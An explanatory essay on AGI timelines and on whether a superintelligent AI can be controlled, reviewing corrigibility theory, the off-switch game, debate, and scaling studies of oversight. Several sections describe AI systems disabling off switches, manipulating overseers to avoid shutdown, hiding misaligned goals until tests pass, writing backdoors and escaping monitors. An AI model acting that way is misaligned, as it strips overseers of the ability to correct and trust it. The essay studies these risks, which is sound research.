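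Learning on the job is one of those ordinary abilities. A new employee improves for months by remembering corrections and noticing what colleagues care about. A language model's training mostly ends before anyone uses it, and notes about earlier conversations are a limited substitute for continued learning. The objection still applies in late 2026, as Patel's video editing shows. Kokotajlo accepts that AI needs far more data than people do, but expects automated research to remove that weakness quickly.

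Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research for years and left to found the company Advanced Machine Intelligence, says that AI needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that it can use to predict the results of its actions. His example is a teenager who already knows how objects move and so learns to drive in about 20 hours. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed training AI to predict what will happen in a simplified representation of the world, rather than every word or pixel.

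LeCun has also given a mathematical reason for doubting language models. If each word has a small chance *e* of an error from which the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of *n* words is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, a 10,000-word answer would be right about once in 20,000 attempts. Results from 2026 are strong evidence against this argument. Models now finish tasks that take people a working week, which they could not do if errors built up in this way. They often notice and correct their mistakes.

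His claim about the physical world has held up better. Erdil predicted that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, so by his account they can't do so yet. But weakness at physical tasks delays HLMI, which includes manual work, more than it delays AGI as LEAP defines it.

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Each of his original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Language models did very badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the official spending limit and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine advance in handling new problems but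 denied that o3 was AGI, and his team later built harder tests, including games without instructions.

Games are a good test of his claim because a player can't rely on having read the answer. In 2025 Erdil told Patel that AI was still "very far" from being able to play any new game from Steam, an online game shop. He now expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027. That would remove one of Erdil's reasons for doubt, but it might not satisfy Chollet, who would ask how much practice the AI had needed. Patel still considers people's ability to learn new games quickly one of the main differences between them and AI.

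Gary Marcus made a broader complaint in his 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, where he pointed out that language models could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. He wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus was badly wrong about mathematics, but he could fairly reply that mathematics suits these hybrids because software can check a proof line by line, and that few jobs allow similar checks.

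All three critics have identified real weaknesses, but predictions that these weaknesses would stop language models have done poorly. Whether the remaining ones delay AGI by decades depends on whether AI can do AI research despite them. If it can do that work without learning on the job as a new employee does, or understanding physical settings such as kitchens, it might find the missing methods itself. If research turns out to be as messy as other jobs, as Erdil suspects, the same weaknesses would slow the search for those methods.

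### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects will take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing new AI methods from building products with them, and both from the slow process by which organisations change to use those products. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI by fairly ordinary means.

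Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electrification. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the floor around the flow of work. That required new buildings, new management and retrained workers, so productivity took decades to rise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect particular caution where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it.

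AI has spread faster, and by the end of 2025 it was assisting with more work tasks than forecasters had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users exaggerates the change. One survey they discuss found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Their point is fair for the first years, but revenue of more than $100 billion suggests many customers have since moved beyond occasional use.

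Adoption has been fastest at the companies that build AI. According to figures Patel collected, the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic said its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Recursive self-improvement needs adoption only at companies like these, so AI could keep improving even if hospitals and law firms changed nothing.

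### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed forecast of the effects. It reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took about eight hours. Respondents forecast how the American economy would develop, first without any assumption about AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

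Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
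|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth and in 20 years at 3.5%. That is a large change, but far smaller than the tenfold acceleration that some people use to define transformative AI. The economists also expected that, under rapid AI progress, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly ten million lost jobs. Their reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies.

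The respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist, so economists who expect little growth are not necessarily predicting late AGI. But 3.5% growth looks low for a world in which machines do most work as cheaply as people and finish years of research in days. Karger and colleagues note that Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey, all before AI's main mathematical results of 2026.

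Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly. Companies need revenue to pay for the next generation of chips, and some skills may be learnable only through use, as self-driving cars improved by driving more miles on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in general. But in a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others in November 2025, they agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. So they disagree with him partly about whether such a system is close, and the history of electric motors can't settle that question.

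## The case that such an AI cannot be reliably constrained

A later date for AGI would give people longer to prepare, but they would still have to constrain it. Some researchers think nobody can reliably constrain an AI much more capable than its overseers, at least with anything like today's methods. Alan Turing raised this worry in a 1951 radio talk, which Stuart Russell quotes in slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2017). Turing thought people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humanity should feel greatly humbled even so.

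The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, doubted that people would recognise in time when to intervene. A machine can do damage before its operators understand what it is doing if it works much faster than they do. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners wanted them to be both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote.

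The statistician I. J. Good was more hopeful. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but on the condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

### The argument in five premises

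Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think nobody is close to meeting Good's condition. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the argument in its most extreme form. They hold that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and current understanding would kill everyone on Earth. Their case builds on earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and it has roughly five premises:

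1. People cannot specify exactly what they want a very capable AI to do.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources.
3. Training selects for behaviour, so developers cannot be sure which goals it produces.
4. An AI more capable than its overseers can anticipate what they will do.
5. The first serious failure may leave nobody able to correct it.

If all five premises are true, developers will probably build an AI that successfully resists correction. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. This somewhat understates the argument's strength, because the premises support one another. For example, an AI that can anticipate its overseers can also hide its goals from them. But Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of their conclusion, so they need to be close to certain of nearly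 every step.

### Specifying the goal

Software already finds solutions that satisfy its instructions but not their purpose. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2002 experiment in which researchers used an evolution-like search to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One winning design generated no signal itself, but used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A more capable AI would find more of these shortcuts, and some could be dangerous.

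Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent a system is puts almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could excel at all of these and have no final goal except calculating digits of pi. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not show that companies are likely to build one with such a strange goal.

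Language models have weakened the premise that goals are too hard to specify. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people, so conveying human values to a machine was easier than many had expected. Russell thinks people don't need to state their goals correctly. He told the Future of Life Institute that an AI should treat requests as evidence of what people want, but "not ground truth". Such an AI would have told King Midas that he didn't really want everything to turn to gold.

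Yudkowsky and his colleagues reply that they have always doubted whether a superintelligence would act on human values, not whether it would understand them. A con artist, for example, can understand honesty without being honest. Soares and colleagues made a similar point in 2015. If an AI is maximising one goal and learns that its programmers meant to give it another, it has a reason to stop them from changing its goal, because the change would be bad for the goal it has now.

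Uncertainty about the goal does not automatically help either. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. Soares and colleagues expect it to investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and to resist anyone who tries to turn it off. The AI is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about the mistaken rule it was given. Russell's off-switch game, a formal model of an AI that defers to people, depends on making the AI uncertain in the right way.

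Barnett's objection is a good answer to the old fear that nobody could explain human values to a machine. The difficulty that remains is training the AI to care about the values it understands.

### Reasons to stay switched on

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, guard its goals and acquire resources unless its designers specifically prevented this. For example, a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this logic.

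Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. His list includes survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Russell's example in Scientific American is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for anything else, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. In a debate with Yann LeCun, quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" that requires no survival instinct or desire for power.

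The result assumes that nothing else matters to the robot. If tampering with the switch carried a penalty of more than 0.05, the robot would leave it alone. LeCun replied in the same debate that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no such safeguards. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee.

Bostrom had already considered limited goals like this one. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if the AI had nothing better to do, it would still have a reason to keep running and use more resources. Soares and colleagues argue that a safeguard such as a penalty for deceiving the programmers gives the AI a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't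 cover. They compare such a penalty to a refrigerator added to a toaster to counteract a heating coil that burns the bread.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, shutdown leads to one final outcome, while staying on keeps nine others within reach. If the ten outcomes are ranked at random, a perfect planner would choose to stay on nine times out of ten.

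Turner has since warned against drawing conclusions about trained AI from this result. Training doesn't pick goals at random, and a trained network isn't a perfect planner. An assistant may have learned many habits, including stopping when someone asks, without having a single goal it pursues at all costs. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies are deliberately training AI to finish long tasks and get past obstacles, which should make it more like a planner over time. That is plausible, but it makes instrumental convergence a prediction about where training leads, which Russell's arithmetic can't settle.

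Bostrom himself qualifies the argument. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. An AI might agree to change its goals to win the trust of a useful partner. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an AI that lacks advanced technology or faces equally powerful rivals. The reasons for seeking unlimited power are therefore strongest for a superintelligence without serious competitors, and considerably weaker for a system that is only slightly better than people at office work.

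### Why a reward for shutting down fails

An obvious remedy is to reward the AI for accepting shutdown, which Soares and colleagues examined in a toy model. They wanted the AI to be corrigible, meaning that it stops when told, does not manipulate its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports when they break, and ensures that any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

In the model, the AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. If they don't press the button, the AI's utility function is *U*ₙ, which rewards its normal work. If they do, its utility function is *U*ₛ, which gives it a reward *c* for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that the AI can have reason to prevent the button press if *c* is too low, and to cause it if *c* is too high.

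Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. At a cost of 1 to its normal work, the AI can either reassure them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected utility is then

- if it leaves them alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*
- if it reassures them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*
- if it alarms them: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c*

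| Reward *c* for shutting down | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Below 7.75 | Reassures the programmers so that they don't press the button |
| 7.75 to 10.25 | Leaves them alone |
| Above 10.25 | Alarms them so that they press it |

An AI in the last row might do something harmful on purpose, simply to get the programmers to shut it down.

The safe range for the reward narrows as the AI loses less utility by manipulating its programmers. If reassuring or alarming them lowered its utility by only 0.1, the reward would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. The safe range also shifts with the AI's circumstances. If the AI won a lottery halfway through its work, staying on would be worth much more, and a reward that had been safe would be too low.

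Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the AI's utility after a press is *U*ₛ + *f*, where

*f* = E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press]

and E stands for the expected value. The AI now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any of its normal work to change the chance of a press. This solves the problem in the table but creates two others.

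One problem concerns the systems that the AI builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take a few extra minutes. The AI won't spend that time, because if the machines kept running after someone pressed the button, *U*ₛ would fall but *f* would rise to make up the loss.

The other problem is that the AI gains by arranging to be shut down whenever it gets bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected payoff from just watching the toss is 5. But the AI could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[*U*ₙ | no press] would be 10, and *f* would raise the payoff in the pressed case to 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin.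 In a more serious setting, it might take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever they failed.

Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory solution. They did not prove that a solution was impossible, and they suggested that one might require abandoning utility maximisation. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that their results follow directly from maximising expected utility, so the results might not apply to an AI that works in some other way.

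*The Shutdown Problem* explores one such way, in which an AI has incomplete preferences. For a run of any given length, it would prefer good work to bad, but it would have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten the press of the button. Training an AI to have exactly these preferences is a separate problem.

### What training produces

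Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI rather than build it. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, but they don't understand most of what the resulting numbers do. The procedure rewards outputs and has no direct way to reward having the right goal.

Reviewers might train an AI system to pay a firm's invoices by rewarding it for payments they approve. The system might learn to make the payments that the finance director would want, or just payments that get past a reviewer. As long as the reviewers catch every mistake, both goals produce the same behaviour, so training rewards them equally. The two goals lead to different behaviour once the system is good enough to get a bad payment past the reviewers.

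The book's main analogy is evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI will likewise end up wanting things that are related to its training but that nobody intended.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Evolution could change only genes, which set up the brain's learning and reward systems, and each person then acquired particular values over a lifetime. Developers, by contrast, adjust the AI's network directly, using examples they choose, and can correct it after every answer. Pope told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he thinks "alignment has been basically solved".

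Pope is right that evolution is weak evidence about machine learning, but dropping the analogy doesn't remove the difficulty with the invoices. Direct adjustment still responds to what the system does, so reviewers who make mistakes will reward some bad behaviour. But uncertainty about an AI's goals doesn't establish that they are terrible. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that almost every goal training might produce would be better served without people.

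Paul Christiano has questioned that step, arguing that even an AI that had taken control might care slightly about people, and that leaving them alive would use only a tiny share of the resources available to it. Yudkowsky replies that a billionaire doesn't hand out money just because the amount is small compared with his fortune. The two disagree about whether people would survive losing control to an AI, but both think that loss of control could happen.

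### Staying ahead of the overseers

An AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". If an AI could do this, good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence that it was aligned, because a misaligned AI could pass the same tests by hiding its goals.

Passing a test is weak evidence that an AI is aligned if a misaligned AI would probably pass too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is misaligned, and that an aligned AI always passes its tests. If a misaligned AI also always passes, the chance is still 20% however many tests the AI passes. But if a misaligned AI fails 30% of tests, and the tests are independent, passing ten in a row reduces the chance to about 0.7%. The premise that tests reveal little about alignment is therefore very strong if a misaligned AI would never fail one, but much weaker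 if it sometimes would.

Nora Belrose and Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that overseers have advantages that no human jailer has had. They can read and change every number in the AI's network, copy the AI, and put it through the same situation thousands of times, while the AI can do none of this to them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that overseers can read the numbers without understanding them, and that a capable AI may be able to tell when it is being tested.

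Specific precautions are also harder to choose against a more capable AI. Bostrom notes that people may be able to predict that a superintelligence will seek resources but not how, since it might use methods nobody has thought of. Similarly, a casual chess player facing a grandmaster knows who will win but not which moves to guard against. Soares and colleagues conclude that it is unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators and rely on it being unable to. Supporters of scalable oversight hope to narrow the gap in ability between the system and its human judges by giving the judges AI help.

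### Only one chance

The last premise separates the control problem from ordinary engineering, where people learn from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but after launch they can't reach it to repair it, and some probes have been lost to mistakes that would have taken minutes to fix on Earth. Likewise, developers can study an AI that is too weak to overpower them, but their methods have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so.

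In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but denies that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. He argues that weaker systems will also deceive people and exploit loopholes, so developers can practise aligning them, and that releasing AI gradually would give developers more chances to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these lessons will carry over, because the AI that matters most will differ from earlier ones in the way that makes it dangerous. They are probably right that some failures will appear only with that AI. But earlier experience could still help, as engineers have landed probes on Mars on the first attempt. How much practice people get also depends on the speed of takeoff. If Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is about right,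 there may be little time to learn.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who debated Yudkowsky in January 2026, suggested that approximate safety from several layers of defence might be enough, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). If three barriers each had a 10% chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail only once in a thousand times. But against a superintelligence, the failures would not be independent. If an AI that could defeat one barrier could also defeat the others, the chance of all three failing would be closer to one in ten. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, which is hard to arrange against an opponent that can search for weaknesses they share.

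### What computability theory proves

A separate argument does without predictions about an AI's goals. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, claim that containment is mathematically impossible. They generously assume that somebody has defined harm precisely, and ask whether a checking program could then decide, for every program and every input, whether running it would harm people. The proof that it could not has four steps:

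1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
2. The new program harms people if *T* eventually halts, and does not if *T* runs for ever.
3. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

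The proof is correct, but it applies equally to ordinary programs such as phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and manage well enough. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, which could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as its input.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes this point about the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with about 40 programs, each with only five internal states, that nobody had been able to prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case of that size without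 needing a method that works for all programs.

A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe, though it will then refuse many harmless ones. Developers can design programs to be easy to prove safe. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can assemble an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from parts and operations already proved safe.

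In the simplest example from Melo and colleagues, a second program judges each of the AI's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the AI and the judging program always finish running, the combined system can never produce an output that the judging program would reject. Melo and colleagues warn that this guarantee can fail when an agent calls a model in a loop, so they would also force the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps.

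A firm could use this approach to prove that its payment software will never send more than £10,000 a day, whatever the AI operating it tries to do. The proof would not prevent the AI from persuading an employee to send more from another account. Alfonseca and colleagues object more broadly that a superintelligence restricted enough to verify would be little use for the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. Melo and colleagues concede that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. A limit on payments is easy to state, but nobody can yet write a program that recognises harm to humanity.

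The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues. In papers and a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that people can never fully explain, predict or control an advanced AI. One of his arguments is a paradox. If someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey, it fails whatever it does. This proves that no machine can carry out every conceivable order, but an AI doesn't need that ability to stop when told.

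His claim about prediction has a similar weakness. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also uses results by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any AI powerful enough to be AGI will be partly unpredictable. That is very likely true, but people can constrain a system without predicting everything it does. For example, a programmer can prove that a strong chess program's next move will be legal even though nobody can predict what the move will be.

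Yampolskiy makes a better argument with his example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeyed literally might stop in the middle of a motorway. A car that waited for a safe place would be using its own judgement, and one that guessed why the passenger wanted to stop would be using even more. Each step makes the car more useful but gives the passenger less direct control. He therefore wants developers to show that they can control a superintelligence before they build one, and this argument does not depend on any impossibility theorem.

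## The case that technical methods can constrain it

Researchers trying to constrain superintelligence argue that the case against them rests on assumptions about how developers build AI, and that developers could build it differently. Developers could make an AI unsure of its goal, use other AIs to help judge its work, choose a design that limits what it can pursue, or use AI to look for a better method. Few of these researchers think they already know how to constrain superintelligence.

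### An AI that is unsure what people want

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch because it is certain of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

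Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Its expected results are

- if it acts at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- if it switches itself off: 0
- if it waits for a person who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting, because the person will stop it only when the action would do harm. If only random events such as lightning could trip the switch, the robot would learn nothing about the action's value from a shutdown, so it would not have this reason to keep the switch working. The robot in this game prefers to leave the decision to the person, whereas the utility adjustment that Soares and colleagues analysed could at best make an AI indifferent to shutdown.

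People also make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, or 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

In this example, 0.4 is also the robot's chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting will wait for a person only if that person makes fewer mistakes than the robot expects to make.

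| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An AI that has learned everything it can from people might be very sure of what they want. It would then have little reason to listen to their objections, which would give it no new information. Yudkowsky and other critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Ignoring the objections would do no harm if the AI were right, but its confidence could come from a mistaken assumption that its designers built in at the start.

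A robot keeps deferring to people for longer when the stakes are higher. If the bad outcome meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, a robot that was 99.9% sure of its action would still defer to anyone with an error rate below about 9%. This helps only if the AI recognises how bad the outcome could be.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and that the cost grows when it has more actions to choose from. For a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve, they calculate the advantage of waiting as

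Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, a measure of the robot's uncertainty. π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's real value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait only to the extent that the person's decisions respond to what is good for her.

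The original game covers a single decision and a simple kind of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot and a person who see different things. Even with a perfectly rational person, the robot sometimes does better by avoiding shutdown, because it knows something she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch and learn more before deciding.

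So an AI can have a reason of its own to accept correction, but that reason weakens as the AI comes to know more than its overseers. The game also assumes that the AI is trying to do what the person wants, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee through training.

### Using AI to judge AI

Scalable oversight deals with the training problem directly. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that people can't give good feedback on a long policy or science report if they don't understand the science, so they need AI's help to judge it.

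Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method, debate, in 2018. Two AIs argue for different answers, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards that AI. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a later version, in which a person moderates the argument.

Suppose a report reaches its conclusion in 1,000 steps, more than a judge has time to check. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can point to one of ten chapters, then one of ten pages in that chapter, then one of ten steps on that page. After three exchanges, the judge has only one step to check. If this always worked, lying would be a losing strategy, and the judge could supervise work she couldn't have done herself.

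In an interview that Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Irving described experiments with people that exposed a flaw in debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a false argument with so many parts that neither debater could find the error. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the liar could reply that an opponent who knew of a real flaw would be able to point to it.

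Barnes had found and fixed several earlier problems with debate, but she could not fix this one, known as obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks it could affect every form of scalable oversight once AI becomes too capable for people to check reliably. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews theoretical progress by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who proved guarantees for one version of debate and then studied the conditions under which debate stays reliable despite obfuscated arguments. But Irving said in June that there was still no good solution, and that nobody could prove, even in a toy setting, that the methods companies use would work for superintelligence.

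### How oversight fares as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested weaker models against stronger ones in four games. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. A 400-point lead means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the weaker side must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
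|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. It is far higher than the rates for the other games, but random play almost never wins those. The rates fall further as the gap grows, except that debate's levels off at about 50%.

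The trends are more encouraging for debate. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But in Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker much more than the defender. Stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

People could oversee a superintelligence in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then using that one to oversee the next. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. If an oversight game gives neither side an advantage at equal ability, an overseer succeeds about 9% of the time against a model 400 Elo points stronger. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the success rate of each step to 24%, but the chance that both succeed is only 6%.

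The result changes if the game favours the overseer by 300 points. One step then succeeds 36% of the time, two steps 41% and three steps 38%. A good oversight method therefore needs a built-in advantage for the weaker side, and even then extra steps have limited benefit.

The percentages in the table come from curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to single-step games, using models from early 2025 or before. Nobody ran the full sequences, and the models acted deceptively because the researchers had told them to. The figures are poor predictions for any real system, but they show how far the method is from ordinary safety standards. American regulators want nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If each new generation of AI carried a 10% chance of permanent loss of control, the chance that people would have lost control by the seventh generation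 would be more than 50%.

### Where Yudkowsky and Irving disagree

Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded. In August 2026 he debated Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference. They took turns stating beliefs, and the listener showed how much he disagreed by how high he held his hand. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving raised his hand high.

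They disagree less than that suggests. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the basic argument for instrumental convergence is right, that evidence from today's models may not apply to superintelligence, and that companies should already have slowed down. But he thinks the companies' current mix of methods could work, and that better theory could show which parts will fail.

Irving's hopeful scenario depends on how a model behaves while it helps to train its successors. A model whose values are close enough to good might reward good behaviour in the next model and correct small errors, but the errors could grow if its values start a little too far off or the training method is wrong. Irving's research is meant to find out which methods have a stable good outcome and how close developers must start to reach it.

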